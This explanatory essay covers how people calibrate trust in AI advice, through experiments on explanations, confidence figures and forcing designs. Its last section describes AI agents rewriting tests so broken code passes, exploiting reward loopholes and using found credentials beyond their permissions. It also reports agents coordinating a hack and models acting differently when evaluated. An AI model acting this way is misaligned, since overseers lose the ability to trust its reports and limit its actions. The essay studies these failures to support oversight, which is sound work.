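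The officers of the *Royal Majesty* apparently did not notice the abbreviations on the GPS display, so knowing what they meant did not help. The drivers on the test track noticed the object but did not act. But the user of the summariser can easily see how long a report is, and she can take as long as she likes to decide what to do about it. Driving experiments may therefore make knowledge look less useful than it would be for many office tasks, where nobody has to act within seconds.

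### General lessons about AI

Teaching people about AI in general is easier than teaching them about every system they may use. The European Union's AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people make informed use of AI systems and be aware of their risks. Haritz and colleagues argue that someone who doesn't understand how a machine-learning system works has no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. They propose that pupils first use a ready-made model, then modify it, and finally build their own. For example, a class might sort animal cards by the animals' features, draw the sorting rules as a tree, and then write the rules as a program.

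The argument that people need to know how a system works to delegate well is too strong as it stands. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned when to rely on Marvin without knowing how it worked, and they had a sound basis for doing so. Haritz and colleagues say that people need to understand, at least at a functional level, what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and how it fails. This is closer to knowing the system's limits and pattern of errors than to knowing its mechanism. A pupil who has built a sorting tree knows why a model can't recognise an animal that its rules don't cover. That is a useful lesson about AI systems in general, but she can't work out from it how many pages a summariser reads.

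Haritz and colleagues propose a framework for teaching but don't test it in an experiment, so it's still unknown whether such lessons improve reliance. They cite research suggesting that AI literacy tends to lower people's trust in systems whose workings they can't see, which is an improvement only for people who trusted those systems too much. They also cite research suggesting that people tend to rely more on a system they believe is useful.

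A 2025 trial tested how doctors trained in AI respond to bad advice from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice available from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. This group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

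The averages include three cases in which neither group saw planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole 11.6-point gap comes from the other three cases, where it would be about 23 points. The training evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice. But every physician in the trial had received it, so we can't tell from the results whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The physicians also couldn't have learned from general training which three answers were wrong. To find those, they had to take the time to apply their medical knowledge.

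### Showing people a system's weaknesses

Telling people about one particular system's weaknesses seems more promising, but the results depend on what they learn. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 members of the British public to assess an AI system that looked for skin cancer in photographs. First, some participants saw no examples of its predictions, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. Another group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the system's prediction a great deal. Everyone then said how much they trusted each of 15 predictions and how accurate they thought it was.

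Neither the confident nor the unconfident examples made much difference. Learning about the system's sensitivity to small changes had small and inconsistent effects on how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance. It had no clear effect on their trust in the system as a whole once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as how readily people trust AI systems. People's judgements also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

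Participants had little chance of doing better, because they learned that the system was fragile but not which of the 15 predictions this had affected. The disclosure therefore only gave them a reason to trust every prediction less. They also never found out whether a prediction was right, whereas Bansal and colleagues' participants were told after every object and had only that feedback to learn from.

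Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. On average, the set explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the system's performance, while the information they received beforehand explained about 3 percent. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. Suppose two people both rate their trust at 70 out of 100, but the system is right 70 percent of the time in the first person's set and 80 percent in the second's. The first person is perfectly calibrated and the second is 10 points off, even though they gave the same rating. The set explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

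More useful descriptions tell people which kinds of cases a system handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers use what they learn from testing a system to write short statements about how it performs on particular groups of cases. For example, a developer may know that a system for detecting fake reviews does badly on very short ones. To discover this herself, a user would need to see many short reviews and find out whether each was fake. In the paper's experiments, such descriptions could improve people's accuracy by helping them spot the system's failures and making them rely on it more where it did well.

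Behzad and colleagues' figures for accuracy on similar cases worked in much the same way, though they did not show how the system reached its predictions. People can therefore delegate better without knowing the mechanism when somebody has already measured where a system fails. Knowing the mechanism is useful for cases that nobody has measured, but few experiments have tested it there. Most studies that gave people information about a mechanism either tested them on errors that the information did not help to predict or left them too little time to use it.

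It is also unclear how long this knowledge lasts. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on attempts to match people's trust to a system's capability and found no field studies. Even Beggiato and Krems's six-week experiment was short compared with the years someone may drive the same car, and the problems drivers never encountered had already begun to fade from their mental models.

Developers can reduce how much users need to remember by displaying a limit when it applies. Lee and See recommend that systems help people to recognise situations that affect what the automation can do, as the explicit cue did in the pothole experiment. Given an 80-page report, the summariser could display a notice that it has not read pages 51 to 80. The user would not have to remember the limit or count the pages, and she would still have time to read the remaining pages herself. Developers cannot write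 a notice for a weakness they have not yet discovered, so she would have to infer it from what she knew of how the program reads.

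## Do explanations of individual answers prevent over-reliance?

A user who doesn't know where a system fails might still catch a wrong answer if it comes with reasons. Suppose a coding assistant writes that a function is safe because line 12 rejects any input longer than 100 characters. The programmer looks at line 12, finds that it only prints the input, and rejects the answer. She can do this without knowing how the assistant has performed in the past or how it works.

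Methods that produce such reasons are called explainable AI. Some highlight the words or the parts of an image that most influenced an answer, and others produce a written rationale. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88 percent agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

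### Reasons that support right and wrong answers alike

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that the system alone was more accurate in those experiments than the people it advised, with or without its help. Anything that made people copy its answers more often would therefore have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanations.

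They therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from a system that was right 84 percent of the time. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a system that was right 65 percent of the time. For each task, some saw only the system's answer and a confidence figure, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words, and for the logic questions, it was a short argument by an expert.

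On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone and 89 percent of the time when they saw the system's answer and confidence figure, which was more accurate than the system alone. When they also saw the highlighted words, they were right 88 percent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, they tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

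For the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points when the system was wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the system less after seeing it make some obvious mistakes, however persuasive its explanations were.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom analyse each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the system's competence, which improves merely because explanations are present. People who do read explanations may still judge them by the wrong features. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that the features of an explanation that made players trust an answer differed from those that predicted a correct one.

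An explanation may also fail to reflect how the system reached its answer. Many methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the original, then report what influenced the simpler model's output. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that the imitation can't match the original completely, because then the original would no longer need explaining. A language model's explanation of its own answer is also just output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

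How much this matters depends on what the user does with the explanation. The programmer doesn't care whether line 12 played any part in the assistant's computation, because she can read line 12. But a doctor who looks at a heatmap of a skin photograph wants to know whether the system based its diagnosis on the mole or on, say, a ruler next to it, and an inaccurate heatmap could falsely reassure her. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that some of these heatmaps change substantially after small changes to the image.

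### When is checking cheaper than solving?

Users may also ignore an explanation because checking it takes as much work as doing the task. To check an argument about a logic question, for example, a person has to read the question and think it through. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh this effort when deciding whether to check an explanation, and that earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved so little effort.

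Suppose a system's answer has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer would lose the user 20 minutes. If she accepts the answer without checking it, she loses 4 minutes on average. She could instead solve the problem herself, or check the explanation and solve the problem only if the explanation is bad. The table shows how many minutes each choice takes on average, including time lost to wrong answers, assuming that a check reveals every error.

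| Task and explanation | Accept unchecked | Solve it herself | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute to solve, 1 minute to check | 4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 6 minutes to solve, 5 minutes to check | 4 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 6 minutes to solve, 1 minute to check | 4 | 6 | 2.2 |

A user should solve an easy problem herself, so an explanation of the answer makes no difference. If the problem is hard and the explanation takes 5 minutes to check, she should accept the answer without checking it, and she will then accept every error. The explanation prevents over-reliance only when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

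Vasconcelos and colleagues found much the same pattern. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the largest ones. Giving the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following the list was slow.

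When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, which fits the account because people then missed out on more money when they got a maze wrong.

But a highlighted path is an unusually good explanation. Anyone who followed it to the end would know for certain whether the answer was right, whereas most explanations expose only some errors. If a check reveals a share d of them, the average cost in the last row of the table becomes

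1 + 0.2 × [6d + 20(1 − d)] = 5 − 2.8d

This is below 4 minutes only if d is more than about 36 percent. If a rationale sounds equally plausible whether the answer is right or wrong, reading it barely helps a user tell which it is, so skipping it is sensible.

### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use checklists, or pause deliberately before a diagnosis, to interrupt a hasty judgement, a practice called cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of the pictures and explained its suggested replacements.

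Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others wait 30 seconds, give their own answer first, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI system | Advice with explanation | Advice with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
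| Pictures the system got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Pictures the system got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With forcing, people accepted 48 percent of the system's wrong identifications, down from 64 percent. They still did much worse on those pictures than people who had no advice. They also seem to have used correct advice less, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Every version with advice included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations themselves did harm. It does show that people still over-relied on the system a great deal when they had explanations.

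Forcing may also make a system less pleasant to use. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they rated their trust in the system and their desire to use it only slightly lower, and neither difference was significant. The main evidence for a trade-off is that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could equally be because people who trust easily give high ratings and accept bad advice, whatever the design.

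Buçinca and colleagues were also concerned that forcing would mostly help people who enjoy hard thinking. When the system was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2 to 11 percent among these people and from 3 to 6 percent among the rest. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, so the difference in benefit may be small.

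Later experiments examined when people should see advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI system advising them was right 92.5 percent of the time. When participants could choose whether to see its answer, they asked for it in about 27 percent of cases. They followed the answers they requested more often than those shown automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

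In another of the experiments, 86 people sometimes saw the system's answer alongside the photographs and sometimes decided first, seeing its answer only if it disagreed with theirs. When they decided first, they handled disagreements well, changing their minds in 59 percent of the cases where the system was right and 16 percent of those where it was wrong.

However, under this arrangement a person who makes the same mistake as the system never gets a warning. When participants decided first, they accepted wrong advice in 0.9 percent of all cases, but in another 1.9 percent they had already made the system's mistake themselves. The total, 2.8 percent, was higher than the 2.1 percent among people who saw the advice from the start. Deciding first reduced how often people rejected correct advice, from 5.6 to 4.0 percent of cases. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between when people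 decided first (93.2 percent) and when they didn't (about 92.3 percent).

### Reasons or a confidence figure?

A confidence figure takes only a moment to read, so it might be a better use of a busy person's attention than an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two on visual puzzles and LSAT questions.

In the main puzzle experiment, 100 students tried to find the missing picture in a pattern. One group worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw answers from an AI system that was right on six of the ten puzzles. When the system was wrong, students who also saw a written explanation found the right answer 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw the probability the system gave to each option.

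The large gap could be due to chance, because each percentage comes from only 80 answers and the differences among the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and the probabilities came from a neural network trained on such puzzles. The two groups therefore saw different mistakes, some of which may have been easier to spot. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups with advice.

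In a smaller experiment with similar puzzles, 27 students saw the system's answer first and the explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, when they saw the explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence. This effect may not generalize, since in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) people were about equally confident with and without explanations.

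The result was the opposite on LSAT questions. Another 80 students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| What students saw | Accepted correct answers | Found the right answer when the system was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
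| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its correct answers and caught more of its errors, so their resolution improved. They were also the only group to beat the system's own 60 percent. (The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for caught errors, so one of them is probably a slip, but the difference in accuracy is large.)

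The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on every option, which may have helped students compare them. Students could also check each comment against the text of the question, whereas a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to match to the pictures. The probabilities helped little because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues note that explanations or other evidence could still expose this kind of error.

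### Who can use an explanation?

People need to know something about a subject to check an explanation of it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested members of the public and primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from a system that was right on ten of them. The table shows how advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

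| What participants saw | When the system was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence figure | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer and language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations increased over-reliance but made people more accurate on average, because the system was usually right. If people responded the same way to weaker systems, explanations would lead to higher accuracy than the confidence figure as long as the system was right more than about 58 percent of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but missing a melanoma is far worse than having a harmless mole examined.

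Members of the public don't seem to have benefited from understanding the reasons. When the system was right, they followed written explanations more than heatmaps or similar images, and the difference was more noticeable when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. When the system was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

The 153 physicians had to name the skin condition in each photograph. Xu and colleagues report that the physicians benefited from the system's help and resisted its errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the published study, that the physicians did best with the system's prediction alone and that the language model's explanations helped them least. Xu interprets this to mean that clinicians check the system against a diagnosis they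 already have in mind, whereas laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks. The physicians' first answer was right only 11.5 percent of the time without help, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Their apparent resistance to errors may partly reflect how hard the task was. Both groups did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before making their own judgement, so medical training didn't protect the physicians completely. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) also cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, and experienced ones didn't benefit significantly.

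Explanations can help specialists too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with a system that gave detailed reasons specific to their field than with one that gave none. The measure averaged their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles.

A larger gain for radiologists is harder to interpret. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis without an explanation. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 percent of cases compared with 75 percent. The radiologists' advantage remained in a statistical model that adjusted for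 this difference, but disappeared when the researchers compared only cases where every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong.

The step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have helped the radiologists reject bad advice. They followed about 30 percent of wrong diagnoses with it and about the same share without it. A third group, which saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, followed the first diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

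Together, the experiments suggest that explanations are most likely to prevent over-reliance when a reader can check them against something other than the system's own output, in less time than she would need to do the task. Almost anyone can check a highlighted path through a large maze this way. A student can check a remark about a logic question by rereading the question, and a dermatologist may be able to check a description of a lesion. But someone worried about a mole usually can't tell whether its border is irregular in the way that matters. If a system is unsure about her photograph, advising her to see a doctor would probably help her more than a long explanation.

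## What does an AI agent's capability leave unknown about its aims?

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and every test then passes. The agent may have fixed the program or rewritten the tests so that a broken program passes them. Both take skill and look the same on her screen. After a hundred such successes, she would know that the agent can get tests to pass, but not whether it tends to produce working programs.

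Purpose, or what a system is for, was the least troublesome of the three grounds of trust when machines were simpler. Lee and See call loyalty, benevolence and shared values the most fundamental elements of trust between people, but those machines could embody only their designers' intentions. An autopilot does not pick a destination or invent a way of getting there. A pilot who knows what its designers built it for, and that it does this well, has little left to ask about its purpose. Lee and See label the horizontal axis of their graph of trust both "automation capability" and "trustworthiness", and for an autopilot the two are nearly the same.

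An agent that chooses its own steps can be capable without having the aims its user wants. The programmer sets the goal, but neither she nor the developer decides how the agent will pursue it. The developer's intentions are also a weaker guide to the agent's aims than they used to be, because developers train a language model instead of writing out its steps. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how designers may reward a system for an imperfect version of what they want, and how the system may then exploit loopholes in the reward. The coding agent does much the same if it rewrites a test. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but training may not have produced that behavior.

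Tomašev and colleagues also treat delegation as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what happens when someone hands a task to a party with different motives. They think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change as agents come to act for many different people and companies. A shopping agent supplied by a retailer, for example, could be excellent at finding products and still steer its user towards the retailer's own, which is what its designers intended but not what its user wants.

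We can speak of an agent's aims if its choices tend towards one result rather than another, even if the agent doesn't want anything.

### Ability and conduct

An agent's ability is what it can do, while its conduct is how it uses the access people give it, including the means it chooses and whether it keeps to its permissions. Suppose an agent asked to speed up a website finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to change a server it had no permission to touch. The website gets faster, so people who look only at results would count this as a success. A weaker agent might have missed the password and failed the task without breaking any rule. Greater ability can therefore make conduct matter more, because it gives an agent more ways around a limit.

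The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly lists mistakes separately from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) likewise compares trust broken by a robot's error with trust broken by its choice. Misconduct can also take considerable skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which, over several days, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

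A long record of good results is also some evidence about an agent's conduct. If its choices tended towards something very different from what its users asked for, it would probably have failed them at some point in 1,000 tasks. Similarly, an employer has good reason to trust a cashier who has worked at the till for years without any money going missing, because the cashier could have taken money on any of those days and somebody counted the till every evening. But an agent may have had no such opportunity to misbehave, and nobody may have been checking.

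Suppose an agent is equally likely to be one of two kinds. One kind always keeps to its permissions. The other keeps to them unless they block its task, and then breaks them 20 percent of the time. The agent completes 1,000 tasks without a recorded breach. If its permissions blocked n of those tasks, and its overseers notice a share d of breaches, an agent of the rule-breaking kind would have had a clean record with probability (1 − 0.2d)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this agent is a rule-breaker is

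(1 − 0.2d)ⁿ / [1 + (1 − 0.2d)ⁿ]

| Tasks that the permissions blocked, out of 1,000 | Chance of a rule-breaker if overseers notice every breach | Chance if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 11% |

If an agent's permissions never got in its way, 1,000 successes don't change the odds that it respects them, however difficult the tasks were. Twenty tasks in which the permissions blocked the agent nearly settle the question, provided its overseers were attentive. A track record is therefore good evidence of whether an agent follows rules when it includes enough occasions on which breaking a rule would have helped and somebody would have noticed.

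An agent's record of following a rule is evidence about its aims only if it could have broken the rule. If an agent left a server alone but couldn't have found the password, its behavior was no sign of restraint. An upgrade that makes an agent more capable can therefore make its old record a poor guide to its conduct, even if its aims haven't changed.

An agent may also behave differently when nobody is testing it. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which leading models, in controlled settings, could detect an evaluation and tailor their behaviour to it. If a rule-breaking agent kept to its permissions in every test, the odds would stay at 50 percent however many tests it passed. Testers would have to make tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use, or collect evidence from ordinary use.

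An overseer learns much more from one breach than from one error. In the example, a breach would prove that the agent is a rule-breaker, whereas a wrong answer hardly changes anyone's estimate of a system that already makes some errors. Real breaches are less clear-cut, since an agent may have misread its instructions. People seem to react to each other similarly. Lee and See cite research in which a mismatch between a manager's stated intentions and actions particularly damaged trust.

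### Looking at how an agent works

The programmer could discover the rewritten tests by reading the log of the agent's actions or the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. Information about the process can thus reveal some of what the results don't show. Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring the process as well as the outcome when a task is long or critical, or when how the agent does it matters as much as the result. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state.

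A model's reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence of its aims. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the AI Security Institute's tests show a weakening of many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model, partly by reading its reasoning. An overseer who can learn less from an agent's reasoning has to rely more on its actions and results. Actions can still show that an agent rewrote a test, but they are less help when the same action could serve either a good plan or a bad one. For example, an agent might copy a company's customer records before an upgrade either to back them up or to steal them.

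In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra and Centeio Jorge tested how people respond when an AI agent describes its own integrity. With an agent's help, 160 people estimated the calories in plates of food. The agent's explanations stressed honesty about its abilities and confidence, transparency about how it reached its decisions, or fairness, meaning openness about risks such as bias in its data. People's trust was appropriate more often with the fairness explanations, but the honesty explanations were better at building trust and at restoring it after it had fallen.

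That warning is useful to designers, but it reveals little about how an agent will behave. An agent that estimates calories has no permissions to overstep, so the explanations could only help people judge its estimates. A dishonest agent could also have produced the same explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) takes its title from its main finding, which came from an experiment in which people judged news headlines and trivia statements. An agent's account of its own honesty is useful only if the user can check it against a record the agent does not control, such as a log.

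### Matching authority to evidence

People who can't be sure of an agent's aims can still limit the harm from guessing wrong. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user called Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Her permission then expires, and she can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes making every such grant of authority verifiable, which would help establish afterwards who had allowed what.

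A limit also reduces how much evidence about conduct a person needs. Suppose an agent saves a company $200 of work on each batch of invoices it pays, and the company's account holds $1,000,000. If misuse could empty the account, the saving justifies the risk only when the chance of misuse is below 0.02 percent per batch. If the bank caps payments at $5,000 per batch, the chance only has to be below 4 percent. By the rule of three, the company would need about 15,000 batches without misuse to show that the chance is below 0.02 percent, but only 75 to show that it is below 4 percent. A batch counts only if the agent could have misused the account and somebody would have noticed. The bank has to enforce the cap, because a cap that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the agent following them.

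Tomašev and colleagues would adjust such limits as evidence accumulates. Under what they call graduated authority, agents with little reputation would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a good one would work with minimal intervention. The limits would also depend on the task: how much harm a failure would do, how easily someone can check the result, and whether the action is reversible, as drafting an email is but sending it is not. An agent would get access to sensitive systems only while it needed it, sometimes after a person had approved. If it passed part of its job to another agent, it could hand over only the access needed for that part. A sudden drop in reputation would cancel access along the whole chain of delegation.

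Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with credentials for particular skills, and adding a score for how well an agent follows safety rules. Scoring conduct separately from ability is an improvement, but even a perfect safety score would be little evidence of the agent's aims if it had never had to give anything up to follow the rules.

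A reviewer's work can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and a reviewer corrects 18 of its 20 mistakes. The company receives 98 good results, concludes that the agent hardly needs supervision and moves the reviewer to another job. It then receives 20 mistakes in every 100 tasks instead of 2. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes basing an agent's authority on its success rate before correction. The same reasoning applies to conduct, since an agent whose overseer blocks every forbidden action will have caused no harm, whatever it attempted.

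Little of this has experimental support. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, and *AESP* (2026), which tries to turn their framework into a working payment protocol, describes their framework as conceptual. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a standard called "justified delegation", under which people would widen a system's authority only as far as it had shown that it was competent, stayed within its authorisation, left evidence of its side effects and could return to a safe state after a failure. The paper presents this standard as a rule of thumb, not as something anyone has measured.

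*DecisionBench* (2026) measures delegation between AI models. When a model was given only the names of the other models it could call on, it delegated 0.02, 0.17 or 0.41 times per task, depending on the set of tasks. The benchmark compares this with delegation when models can also read profiles of the others, based on figures that include success rates, speed and cost. These figures describe ability, so a model that delegates well on this test might still hand work to a model that ignores its permissions.

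Restricting access is established practice in computer security, so companies can cap an agent's spending without waiting for experiments. But they lack evidence that an agent's good record justifies fewer restrictions.

### Is calibration the right goal?

Some researchers think matching trust to capability is too narrow a goal, including John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review that made calibration a standard idea. In 2021, he and Erin Chiou argued that researchers studying calibration ask how automation influences people but neglect how people can influence automation. They think designers should aim for responsiveness, meaning that automation adjusts to the people it works with and helps resolve conflicts between goals.

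A programmer whose trust in the coding agent was perfectly calibrated would know how often it rewrites tests, and could check its work accordingly. If the agent were also responsive, it would ask her before changing anything whether the fault was in the program or the test, which she might not have thought about until it asked.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hypothetical hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees to shelter under, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about which path was shorter, but it had not helped her ask whether she needed the shortest path, or whether she should wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone with more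 experience.

Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for "small-world" problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. They object to using it for "large-world" problems, in which some of this is unknown or unknowable. Calibration requires a correct answer to compare with the system's output, and many personal, medical and legal decisions don't have one. It also requires the user's goals to stay the same, but an AI system may change them during the conversation. They see accepting a system's recommendation as only one way to cope with uncertainty; others include following a rule and proceeding in small steps. They would like AI systems to help people work out what the decision is and how to approach it, as well as which option to choose.

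They anticipate the reply that calibration only needs better mathematics, such as Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance. They argue that such a measure works because somebody has already settled what the decision is and what each outcome is worth. This is a fair criticism of many trust experiments. When participants have to pick one of two labels for a photograph, the experimenters have already done most of the difficult thinking.

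It does less damage to calibration itself. The hiker's trust lacked functional specificity because she relied on a tool that was good at measuring distance to choose a safe route in a storm. If she had trusted it only about distance, she would have had to consider the weather herself. That might not have been enough, since she may not have known what else to consider. But she would also have to trust a system that helped her think through the decision. If it suggested turning back, she would have to judge how good its suggestions of that kind usually were. And if it could change what she wanted, she would have more reason to ask whose purposes it served.

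Responsiveness has the same limitation. An agent can ask the right questions and agree to leave the tests alone, then rewrite them. Its user therefore needs to calibrate trust to how likely the agent is to do what it has agreed to, as well as to its ability.

Another advantage of calibration is that researchers can measure its failures by counting the wrong answers people accept and the right ones they reject. They have no comparable way to measure how well a person and a machine have explored an uncertain decision. Benk and Sokol admit that it is hard to judge a decision by its process when the outcome is bad, such as a hiker's head injury. Much delegated work also contains small-world questions, such as whether an invoice matches an order. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a large task until someone can verify the result of each part, which would create more of these questions.

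Trust should not be calibrated to capability alone, because trust concerns whether an agent will help, and an agent may be able to help but not do so. A programmer who uses a coding agent therefore needs to know how often programs that pass their tests work. She can start to find out by reading a random sample of the files the agent has changed.
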